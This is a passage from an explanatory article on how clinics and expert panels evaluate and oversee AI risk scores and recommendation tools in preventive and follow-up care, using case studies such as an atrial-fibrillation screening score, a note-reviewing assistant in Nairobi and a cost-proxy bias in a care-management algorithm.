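# Evaluating AI assistance in preventive and follow-up care: how clinicians and other experts judge it and decide with it

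## What AI assistance in preventive and follow-up care does, and where people come in

AI assistance in preventive and follow-up care is software that helps clinicians decide whom to test, treat or see again. Preventive care aims to stop a disease from arising or to find it before it causes symptoms. Follow-up care is the planned contact after a diagnosis, a treatment, an abnormal finding or a hospital stay. The software produces risk predictions and recommendations. A risk prediction is an estimated probability that a patient will have a particular outcome within a given time, such as a 4% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. A recommendation proposes an action, such as a test, a drug, a referral or a date for the next visit, often without giving a probability. Some products provide both, but a risk prediction does not itself include advice.

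A group first has to judge whether a clinic should use the software at all, and a clinician then has to decide, with each patient, what to do about its output.

### A heart-check score and a note reviewer

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm and a common cause of stroke. Many people have it without knowing. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower the risk of stroke, which is a reason to look for the condition, but checking everybody would take a great many heart recordings to find few cases. *Risk-Guided Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Electronic Health Records* (Nadarajah, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND-AF 2.0, a score for choosing whom to check. It needs only age, sex and whether the patient has each of ten diagnoses, among them heart failure, diabetes and high blood pressure. A random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees,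 uses these twelve items to estimate the chance that a doctor will diagnose atrial fibrillation within six months. An earlier version needed 75 items and ranked patients about equally well. The shorter list lets the score run on ordinary records.

The researchers then tried the score at 15 British primary care sites. They screened 127,216 patients for eligibility and invited 17,063 by text and post. Of these, 1,923 recorded their own heart rhythm with a handheld device four times a day for three weeks. All of them already had enough other risk factors for stroke to warrant anticoagulants if they were found to have atrial fibrillation. It was found in 46 of the 1,021 people with a high score (4.5%) and 5 of the 902 with a low score (0.6%). The score was used only to choose whom to invite. Two heart-rhythm specialists, who did not know the scores, confirmed every diagnosis, and each patient's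 family doctor decided on treatment. The National Health Service (NHS) is now piloting the score in routine practice, though no randomised trial has yet shown that using it prevents strokes.

AI Consult uses a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, to give recommendations to clinicians at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. The tool is built into Penda's electronic record and automatically comments on the officer's note as they write up the consultation, with a red alert where the model classifies the documented care as wrong or harmful. The officer may accept, modify or disregard the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that found no significant difference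 in treatment failure, and puts the running cost at four US cents per patient.

Most of those patients had acute problems, and 60% had a fever or an infection, so preventive care took place during visits for other problems. A note about a cough may also include a raised blood pressure reading, and the trial tracked whether officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure, identified people at risk of diabetes and referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. Such a tool can only help in visits where clinicians use it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found recorded use in 47% of visits eight months after Penda introduced AI Consult, and some clinicians bypassed it because they felt sure about the patient's complaint.

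Risk scores and comments on consultation notes have to be checked differently. If a score gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk each, about 50 of them should have the outcome, and anyone with the records can count how many did. To check a comment, someone with clinical knowledge has to read it and judge whether it is true, whether it leaves out something important and whether it suits the patient.

### How widely hospitals and doctors use such systems

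In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief from ASTP, the federal office for health information technology. Healthcare Dive's article on the brief gives 81% for urban hospitals and 56% for rural ones. Of the hospitals with these tools, 82% said they had evaluated them for accuracy, 74% said they had evaluated them for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored them after launch. These figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could cover anything from a thorough local study to a quick check of the vendor's figures.

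Generative AI, which includes note reviewers, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in the record in 2024 and a further 24.7% planned to within a year. All these hospital figures are now two years old. In an American Medical Association survey cited by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, 81% of physicians reported awareness or use of AI in early 2026, up from 38% in 2023, but the question did not separate awareness from use. None of the surveys separates preventive and follow-up care from the rest of medicine, so any estimate of AI use there is a guess.

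### How this care differs from emergency care

Preventive care gives doctors very little of the evidence they have when they suspect a heart attack in an emergency department. There, the patient is in pain, a test gives an answer within hours, and the doctor usually has some idea by the next day of whether the suspicion was right.

The patient often feels well. *First of its kind algorithm helping to identify hidden heart condition*, from Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust, describes a man in the heart-check study who never had a symptom and now takes several pills a day. Without the invitation, the first sign might have been a stroke. A clinician who looks at a patient like him sees nothing that would confirm or contradict the score. The patient also didn't ask for help, so there needs to be a stronger reason to disturb him.

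The outcome may also be years away. The British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the risk of a heart attack up to a decade ahead. A doctor who acts on such an estimate today may not learn the outcome until 2036. Even then, if the patient took tablets and had no heart attack, it will be unclear whether the tablets prevented one.

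A clinic has few places for outreach, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk above which the clinic offers action. Nadarajah and colleagues set theirs at a score of 0.0053, which marks off roughly the top tenth of the general population. Read as a probability, that is about 1 in 190, so "high risk" here means high compared with other people. They calculated that a stricter threshold of 0.0070 would have caught 33 of the 51 cases instead of 46, while the share of flagged people who had the condition would have risen only from 4.5% to 4.7%. About 300 fewer people would have had to do three weeks of recordings, but 13 more cases would have been missed. Whether that trade is sensible depends a good deal on how many recorders the clinic owns.

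Software can recalculate a score every year or every night, and each run can produce another false alarm. If a yearly check wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and its errors are independent from year to year, about 40% of healthy people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have had at least one false alarm after ten years. Real errors are not independent, because each calculation uses much of the same information, such as age and old diagnoses. So fewer than 40% get a false alarm, but those people get it repeatedly.

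Finally, unneeded tests do harm. Of the 1,021 people with a high score, 975 recorded their heart rhythm for three weeks and the device detected no atrial fibrillation. That is a mild burden as medical tests go, but Nadarajah and colleagues count needless cost and anxiety among the reasons to choose patients carefully. Experts also disagree about whether screening for atrial fibrillation is worthwhile. European cardiology guidelines support it from the age of 75, or from 65 for people with additional stroke risk factors. The US Preventive Services Task Force does not support it, because it lacks compelling evidence that patients end up better off.

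### In, on and out of the loop

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), in its *Proposed Policy Positions*, describes "human-in-the-loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". In this field, it is best to define the phrase by whether and when a person reviews the AI's action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the AI's output before anything happens to the patient. With a human on the loop, the AI's action goes ahead while a person supervises it or reviews it afterwards. With a human out of the loop, the software decides and acts without human review. An AMIA diagram shows the same three arrangements, but Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, found no standard terminology across fields. They list further variants with humans "over", "under" and "along" the loop.

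One system can also fit two of these descriptions. If software sends a heart-check invitation to everyone above the threshold, nobody approves each letter, but a doctor must still prescribe any anticoagulant. In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) proposes an agent that prepares routine packages of work for a clinician to review, and calls the arrangement human-on-the-loop. That label fits the preparation, but any step that waits for the clinician's approval has a human in the loop.

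Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, avoid this problem by classifying each task-action pair in the workflow where it runs, instead of the product as a whole. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published their proposal in November 2026, and it has five levels. The level names below are theirs, and the tasks are illustrations.

| Level | What the software does | A task at this level | What a person does |
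|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows facts | Lists a diabetic patient's latest eye, foot and kidney checks before the annual review | Draws the conclusions |
| A1, advisory decision support | Proposes an action but prepares nothing that could run | Comments on a consultation note that a raised blood pressure needs a repeat reading | Decides, and places any order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that is ready to go | Drafts a kidney blood test for a patient just home after heart failure | Approves or rejects this order for this patient |
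| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts by itself within set limits | Books overdue diabetic eye checks and passes anyone with new symptoms to a nurse | Sets the limits, supervises, takes the exceptions |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs care over time and adapts its plan | Adjusts blood pressure tablets over months from home readings | Supervises the whole without approving each change |

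At A2, unlike A1, the software drafts orders that can be carried out with one click, such as an order for a blood test. Liu and Liu want that click to be an explicit and informed decision about the particular patient. At A3, the software places orders without the click. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, makes the same distinction between drafting orders for approval and placing them autonomously. It adds that human oversight matters most before actions that are grave or hard to reverse, and much less when it is a nominal final check. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly sorts kidney care tasks by risk. Software may monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests by itself, while riskier steps need a clinician's confirmation or are escalated to someone more senior.

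The level for heart-check invitations depends on the workflow. If the software gives a practice nurse a list of names and the nurse decides whom to invite, inviting is at A1. If the software sends the letters itself, inviting is at A3, even with the same score and threshold. The levels track who has the authority to carry out an action, not how much influence the system has, so advice that busy clinicians accept nearly every time is still A1. The scheme is new, and Liu and Liu say that others must still test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

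PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) places most commercial products on the two lowest steps of its four-step scale, assistive and semi-autonomous. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise finds that people still supervise most of what current AI agents do, and predicts that software will get more autonomy in some tasks, including protocol-based follow-up. PHTI argues that the full value of clinical AI depends on moving up the scale, whereas Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. The right level seems easier to decide one task at a time, because errors differ in how much harm they do. A wrongly booked eye check wastes someone's afternoon, but a wrong increase in blood pressure tablets can lead to a fall and a broken hip.

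### Judging the system and deciding on the patient

Even when the action is specified, "human in the loop" covers several kinds of work. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) applies the phrase to specialists who label training images before a model goes into use and to clinicians who correct its output afterwards. AMIA separates four loops, for design, clinical use, governance and learning after launch. For a clinic considering adopting a system, the distinction between governance and clinical use matters most, because different people do the work and they look at different evidence.

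An evaluation panel, a group from several disciplines, handles governance by judging whether and how a clinic may use a system. For the heart-check score, the panel would ask whether the predictions are accurate for the clinic's own population, where to set the threshold, and who will look after the people the score flags. In clinical use, a clinician or care team makes a case decision with one patient, such as whether a woman of 82 who has atrial fibrillation and has fallen twice this winter should start an anticoagulant. A case decision that departs from the AI's output is an override.

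Neither job can replace the other. A family doctor who follows up five patients with high scores and finds atrial fibrillation in none of them has learned little about whether the score works. If 4.5% of such patients have the condition, as in the British study, five in a row will be free of it 79% of the time (0.955⁵), and twenty in a row 40% of the time. Telling a good score from a worthless one takes hundreds of patients and someone whose job is to count them. AMIA makes a similar point about medical training, which does not teach clinicians how algorithms work, though hospitals expect them to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

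The panel, by contrast, can know the error rate to a decimal place but has not heard about the two falls.

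## Putting together the evaluation panel and reaching a joint judgement

A panel will miss an error if none of its members would recognise it. A statistician can confirm that a model ranks patients well without knowing that one of its inputs is recorded only after the diagnosis. An emergency doctor would spot that problem but might not ask whether the model works as well at the hospital's other campus. A team of clinicians and data scientists in San Francisco found both faults in one head-injury model.

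### Who sits on the panel

The table lists the core members, with invented examples for a clinic that is thinking of adopting the FIND-AF heart-check score.

| Member | Errors this person can notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Inputs or advice that make no medical sense | The score flags people who already have atrial fibrillation under an old diagnosis code |
| Nurse or care coordinator | Work that nobody has time to do | The score flags 300 people a month and the clinic owns 20 recorders |
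| Statistician | A good average that hides a bad result | The score ranks patients well in the city practice and poorly in the rural one |
| Engineer | Data that arrive late, empty or in another format | A software update drops the code for heart failure, and scores fall overnight |
| Ethicist or lawyer | Missing consent, unfair burdens, unclear responsibility | Nobody has decided who must chase a flagged patient who never replies |
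| Patient | Arrangements that fail in ordinary life | A text about stroke risk arrives on Friday night and the phone line opens on Monday |

An evaluation panel usually needs more than one clinician. In *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) draw on five assessments of AI systems, four of them in health care. They found that doctors who treat different populations raise different concerns about fairness, and that a general physician may expect something different from a tool than a dermatologist does.

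Clinicians and AI experts also ask for different information. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. A panel of only AI experts could therefore approve a score that has excellent metrics but no instructions for the nurse who has to act on it.

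Vetter and colleagues found that teams of 10 to 20 people were the most efficient. One of their assessments involved more than 40 experts, who raised over 50 issues in such different terms that the organisers had to write software to find the duplicates. Their sample team has 15 people, including three domain experts, three technical experts, two ethicists and two lawyers. It includes no patients, although they list representatives of affected people among the required roles. A small network of clinics could probably fill the six roles in the table with eight or nine people.

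### Rating before talking

If a senior cardiologist opens the meeting by praising the score, a care coordinator may keep her doubts about staffing to herself. In the following procedure, she writes them down before the discussion starts.

1. Each member reads the same evidence and rates the system alone, in writing, with a reason for each rating.
2. The chair shows the spread of ratings without names, and the panel discusses the questions that divide it.
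3. Each member rates the system again, alone.
4. The chair records the decision, its conditions and any dissent, in the dissenters' own words.
5. A named person with the power to refuse launch signs or refuses.

The first three steps draw most on the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. In its classic form, the experts never meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a coordinator's summary of the answers, and then answer again. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi in 1999. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures, and many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. The research therefore gives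 fair support for using some structure, but little for choosing any particular procedure.

In classic Delphi the panel members don't meet, so an engineer and a nurse can't question each other directly. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which medical panels use to judge when a test or an operation is warranted, members meet between two rounds of private rating. They rate each question from 1 to 9. Suppose nine people rate the statement "this clinic can look after everyone the score flags", and they give 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 2. The median of 7 favours the statement, but the panel is still in disagreement. Under the method's usual rule, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. If the three low ratings came from the nurse, the care coordinator and the patient, the panel needs to hear their reasons before it goes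 further. The spread of ratings is enough for a decision like this, and formal agreement statistics become useful when reviewers grade hundreds of written recommendations.

Vetter and colleagues arrived at a similar order of steps by trial and error. Each of their working groups is made up of people with a common background and writes its report before seeing the other groups' reports. When two experts disagree and both have good evidence, the team records both views. They believe this reduces bias but did not compare it with open discussion.

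The fifth step, unlike the others, comes from the concern that a panel can be right and still have no effect. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a system's owners may have reasons to ignore the panel's findings or withhold information. Someone therefore needs the authority to reject the system, preferably someone who did not choose it.

### Using scenarios to find conflicts

Vetter and colleagues draw their lessons from Z-Inspection, a voluntary three-stage process for assessing AI systems. An international group of researchers and practitioners developed it.

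In the set-up stage, the team checks for conflicts of interest, recruits experts and agrees on what it will examine. Outside vendors may not join the team.

The assess stage starts with scenarios, which describe who uses the system, where, and what each person wants from it. The owners present the system, and the team asks them for claims it can verify. The working groups then describe problems in their own words and map each one onto the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which have four principles and seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight. In doing so, a lawyer and a programmer who have described the same problem differently must find a common name for it. Finally, members from every group merge their lists of problems.

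In the resolve stage, the team recommends changes and, where needed, a plan for monitoring.

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied the first two stages to software used on Copenhagen's emergency phone line. Dispatchers were failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and a start-up built software that monitors each call and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. On 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, the software recognised cardiac arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. It also raised more false alarms, with 21% of its alerts correct, compared with 33% for dispatchers. A randomised trial of 5,242 calls then found that dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. The system was already in routine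 use when the trial's results came out.

About 30 people took part in the assessment. They walked through a call from the bystander's first words to the ambulance's arrival, then split into four groups: ethics, law and health care, health care alone, and machine learning. Their merged list had ten issues and nine tensions between values. One issue was what dispatchers should do when they disagree with an alert. Requiring them to obey the software might save lives, because it catches more cardiac arrests than they do, but it would also take the decision away from the trained person on the phone. The software missed more cardiac arrests when callers had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. It was also unclear whether the software legally counted as a medical device.

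The group also suggested reasons for the disappointing trial. Dispatchers may not have trusted an alert that came without an explanation, or may have tired of alerts that were wrong four times out of five. Dispatchers had helped to design the alert, and the group wondered whether they had favoured one that was easy to ignore. The group had not tested any of these ideas, though all of them are testable.

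The group's labels for the tensions are less convincing. It called eight of the nine "true dilemmas", meaning that any system for the same problem would face them. One of these was fairness against accuracy, but the group traced that tension partly to the training calls, and a more varied set of calls might have improved both. The paper also stops before the group had verified any claims or made recommendations, so it shows that scenarios reveal problems but doesn't show that Copenhagen fixed any.

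### Asking why a model makes its predictions

A panel can also start from the model's inner workings. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes a nine-member panel that examined models predicting health measurements and patient characteristics from chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. The panel consisted of four AI researchers, a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a user-experience researcher and two social scientists trained in epidemiology. UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI* announced the study's journal publication in 2026.

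The panel worked from animated images. A second AI model altered one visible feature of a picture at a time, such as the paleness of the eyelid, and showed which changes moved the prediction most. The clinicians first put each feature into plain words and proposed a medical explanation. The social scientists and the user-experience researcher then looked for other explanations, the whole panel discussed them, and together they sorted the findings into four categories:

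- known associations
- known associations that need more statistical work
- new associations that need study
- associations that probably reflect confounding or another bias

Confounding means that a third factor produces the link between two others.

One model predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, partly from eyeliner. The clinicians sensibly explained that menstruation can cause anaemia and that women wear more eyeliner than men. Other panel members asked who was in the dataset and whether dark eyeliner stood out more on some skin tones. They proposed running the model on women only, or on pictures with lighter eyeliner. If the model does rely on make-up, it could underestimate the risk for an anaemic woman who wears none.

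Another model linked larger upper lungs with patients not being Black. A clinician pointed out that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) enlarges the lungs and is more common in white people. The panel then considered that Black patients get less screening and fewer diagnoses for COPD, and put the finding in the fourth category.

The same questions apply to a score that uses diagnosis codes. A patient with no diabetes code may be healthy or may rarely see a doctor.

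This panel's judgement calls for caution. Its hypotheses still need testing, as Bennett and colleagues say. The clinicians gave their explanation first, so the others were reacting to it. Separate written explanations would have avoided that. All nine members worked at Google or on contract there, Google paid for the study, and the model's developers took part in the consensus. Z-Inspection would have kept an outside vendor's developers off the team. But the panel depended on the developers' knowledge of the data, and a panel that excludes them may have to guess. A reasonable compromise is for developers to answer questions and leave before the rating.

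When the panel met, there were few practical methods for expert review that included social scientists. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), which presents the imaging findings themselves, reports this shortage.

### Correcting a model's predictors round by round

The best measurements of what experts add come from earlier, while a team is still building the model. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, a method in which an AI agent searches for useful questions to ask about patients and people correct the search. The agent reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the note mentions that the patient lost consciousness. It answers each question for every patient, fits a simple model and keeps the questions that predict best. The team then reviews the questions,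 the answers and the wrong predictions, and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the code for the next round.

The first test concerned children who came to an emergency department after a head injury. The model used five questions to predict which of them had a traumatic brain injury. One emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists reviewed it. Feng and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

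| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | The model used "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn from the scan, and whether the note mentioned a coma scale | Removed children with earlier scan results and required questions about the patient, not the note |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each predictor to point in the medically expected direction |
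| 3 | 0.90 | AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | Stopped |

The first of the four models had the highest AUC but was the worst one to use. Many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, so the model's predictions relied partly on that diagnosis. An automatic search for the highest AUC would have kept this model. The gain at Mission Bay came from a person asking how well the model performed at each campus.

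In the second test, an anaesthesiologist, an analyst and two data scientists worked on predicting kidney injury after general surgery. Over three rounds, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and then to 0.73. The largest gain came after the team told the agent to consider the type of operation as well as the patient. This gain overstates what the experts added, because the researchers' starting instructions had limited the agent to patient characteristics. On patients from a later period, the three AUCs were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The third round made the questions more precise but did not improve the AUC for these patients.

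Feng and colleagues found no significant improvement when the agent searched for longer within a round, which suggests that extra computing time does not replace the team. They also built models from a single list of risk factors, with no review. These reached 0.88 for head injury and 0.70 for kidney injury, only 0.03 below HACHI's final models, though the gap for kidney injury widened to 0.09 on the later patients. An AI search tool supplied much or all of each list, so the comparison does not show how HACHI's models would perform against a clinician's own first attempt. All the data were historical and came from one academic centre, and no second team tried to repeat the result. The teams included no nurse, ethicist or patient, so the study cannot show what those members would add.

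### Where published guidance leaves clinicians out

The brain-bleed fault arose during data preparation. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, a 2026 review by Evans, Bryant and colleagues from the University of Leeds, examined 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising such tools. None recommends involving practitioners in data preparation or in surveillance after launch, where they could report safety concerns. Nine make no recommendation about involving practitioners at all.

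The other 23 frameworks mostly describe practitioners as users whose training or satisfaction a developer should consider. Fewer describe them as experts who could, for example, choose candidate predictors or check outputs for errors before a live test. None of the formal reporting guidelines, the checklists that journals use, includes that expert role. Evans and colleagues worry that developers treat these checklists as instructions for doing the work, and so leave clinicians out wherever the checklists do.

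The review covers frameworks published up to September 2024 and excludes those for particular specialties, so newer or narrower guidance may do better. It describes what the frameworks recommend, and developers may do something different. But even a clinic that fully follows a well-known checklist could still have no clinician look at how the data were produced. People who work on the wards know, for example, that one hospital codes a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one, or that patients from elsewhere bring their scans with them.

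### Making room for patients

Involving patients is widely recommended, but many teams find it hard. *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Heaney-Huls, Lobach and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 US projects through documents and interviews with project researchers. The projects' tools included text messages offering diabetes tests, an app for preventing falls and a calculator for lung cancer screening. Most were not AI, but the difficulties of involving patients are much the same for AI tools.

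The patients who volunteered to help with design were often unrepresentative, and online sessions attracted people who were already comfortable with computers. In group sessions, louder participants could drown out the rest. Some patients commented on things the designers could not change, and others had trouble picturing when the tool would appear. Teams also ran short of staff and time to turn comments into changes.

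The other two difficulties came up once patients were using the tools. Many ignored the patient portal, even after repeated reminders. One team switched to tablets in the waiting room but still missed patients who did not engage with technology. Some patients also got recommendations at times of day when they could not act on them.

The projects' remedies also suit an evaluation panel. Teams can pay patients for their time, offer meetings in person, and interview people one at a time. Sending patients a written scenario beforehand, such as a letter about stroke risk and what happens after it, gives them something concrete to judge. An engineer in the room can say which suggestions are feasible, and the team should later tell patients what it changed. Heaney-Huls and colleagues got their information from researchers, so patients might describe the sessions less favourably.

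This suggests including at least two patients on the panel, one of whom has little confidence with computers, and offering an interview to anyone who would find the rating form difficult. Bennett and colleagues regret not having deliberately recruited Black members with experience of racism, because some of their findings concerned race. A clinic could likewise recruit people from whichever group its system is likely to serve worst.

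### Whether panels are worth the trouble

Critics can fairly say that panels are slow, that members defer to whoever has the most status, and that panels merely lend legitimacy to decisions managers have already made.

Evaluation panels can be slow. Zicari and colleagues say that their group would have talked "interminably" without a fixed form to fill in. Experts on Z-Inspection teams are also unpaid, which has ruled out time-consuming work such as code reviews. HACHI's teams, which were small and had specific outputs to review, spent one or two hours on each round, or between three and eight hours in all. A clinic could reserve the full panel for systems that can do serious harm and have three people evaluate an appointment reminder system.

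Deference is harder to rule out. Vetter and colleagues saw owners try to control the account of how their system would affect people, and Bennett and colleagues say that a panel needs skilled facilitation to stop members from relying on privilege and power. Judging by the Delphi experiments, private ratings should help, but those experiments did not involve hospital staff who have to keep working together afterwards.

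The strongest criticism of these panels is that they are only for show. Copenhagen's system was already in use before the assessment, which could not have stopped it. A few examples suggest that panels can change a tool. In one Z-Inspection project, a disagreement between experts led the developers of a skin cancer tool to refine its main goal. HACHI's teams removed a serious fault and improved a model's performance at the campus where it had worked less well. But neither project measured whether patients did better, and Evans and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to study how clinical insight might make these tools more trustworthy.

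A hospital can check its panel by counting how many systems the panel has refused, delayed or changed. If the count is still zero after 20 reviews, the panel's members probably felt unable to say no, though every system may have been good enough to accept as proposed.

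## Defining the decision, the outcome and the kind of risk to be predicted

Members of a panel can rate the same risk score highly while picturing different uses for it. A cardiologist may want to find undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, while a care coordinator may want a list of people to phone. Before assessing accuracy, the panel should agree on one sentence that states which patients the system is for, when it makes the prediction, what outcome it predicts and over what period, and who will take what action as a result.

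### Writing the sentence

For the heart-check score, the sentence might read: "On the first of each month, the score estimates the chance that a patient over 65 with no recorded atrial fibrillation will be diagnosed with it within six months, and the practice nurse offers a three-week home recording to everyone who scores above 0.0053."

The panel will usually have to write this itself. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers presenting new prediction models seldom say how the predictions should support a treatment decision.

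How well a model predicts can depend on when it is used. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance came from doctors' suspicions, which entered the model through their orders. An updated version lost very little performance in a similar test, so a panel has to check the version it would buy.

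The same thing could happen in follow-up care. If a readmission score rises because a doctor has just booked an urgent heart failure appointment, the nurse who gets the alert learns only what the doctor already knew. Yang and colleagues want developers to specify the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, the time horizon and how often the prediction updates. Developers should then check which inputs exist when the prediction is made, and whether those inputs come from routine monitoring or were recorded because someone suspected a problem.

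The sentence also has to name an action and a person. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains that "using the model" does not define what happens to a patient, because clinicians may modify a recommendation or not carry out a treatment they intended. A panel therefore has nothing to evaluate if the sentence ends "to support clinical decisions". It also helps to state what patients would get otherwise. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) lists the actions compared, the population and the outcome among the main parts of any clear causal question. For the heart check, the alternative might be a pulse check at the patient's next visit.

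### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The heart-check score predicts a diagnosis, but the clinic wants to find the disease, including in people who rarely see a doctor. Nearly every model built from health records uses a proxy, which is a recorded outcome that substitutes for the one people want to predict.

Proxies can mislead. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These predictors identify people who use a lot of health care but are not relevant to stroke itself.

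*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs. Predicting costs seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money.

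The records came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. This happened because the score predicted costs, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of barriers such as transport, work and distrust of the health system. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

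In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models the same way, changing only the outcome. The table shows who was in each model's top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
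|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models look respectable on ordinary measures, yet the choice between them nearly doubles the share of Black patients who would get help.

Doctors did little to correct the problem because they were choosing from a list already sorted by the wrong outcome. The hospital asked them to consider every patient whose score was above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

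The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index combining health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. They planned to build better health measures into a later version.

Checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs has since become standard, and the bias checklist includes it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a proxy audit before launch, in which the developer and the health system establish what the target measures and for whom. Statistical tools have also improved. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that detected the distorted cost outcome using data from 1,024 patients,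 about 3% of the available data, so a fairly small health system could run such a check.

A panel still has to ask whether an algorithm predicts the right outcome, because routine tests can miss it when it doesn't. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that an algorithm can meet fairness criteria for groups while predicting the wrong thing. Comparing accuracy between groups, which is part of the local data check, helps only if the panel measures accuracy against the outcome it cares about.

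*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates outcomes of interest that nobody can observe from those that could be measured if practical barriers were removed, such as detailed assessments of health needs. A clinic could do these assessments for a few hundred patients and check whether the proxy ranks the patients in a similar order.

### Risk under past care, without treatment and under intervention

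Even when a model predicts the right outcome, it usually doesn't estimate the patient's risk without treatment. If a model gives a woman a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, her doctor may still read this as her risk if nobody treats her.

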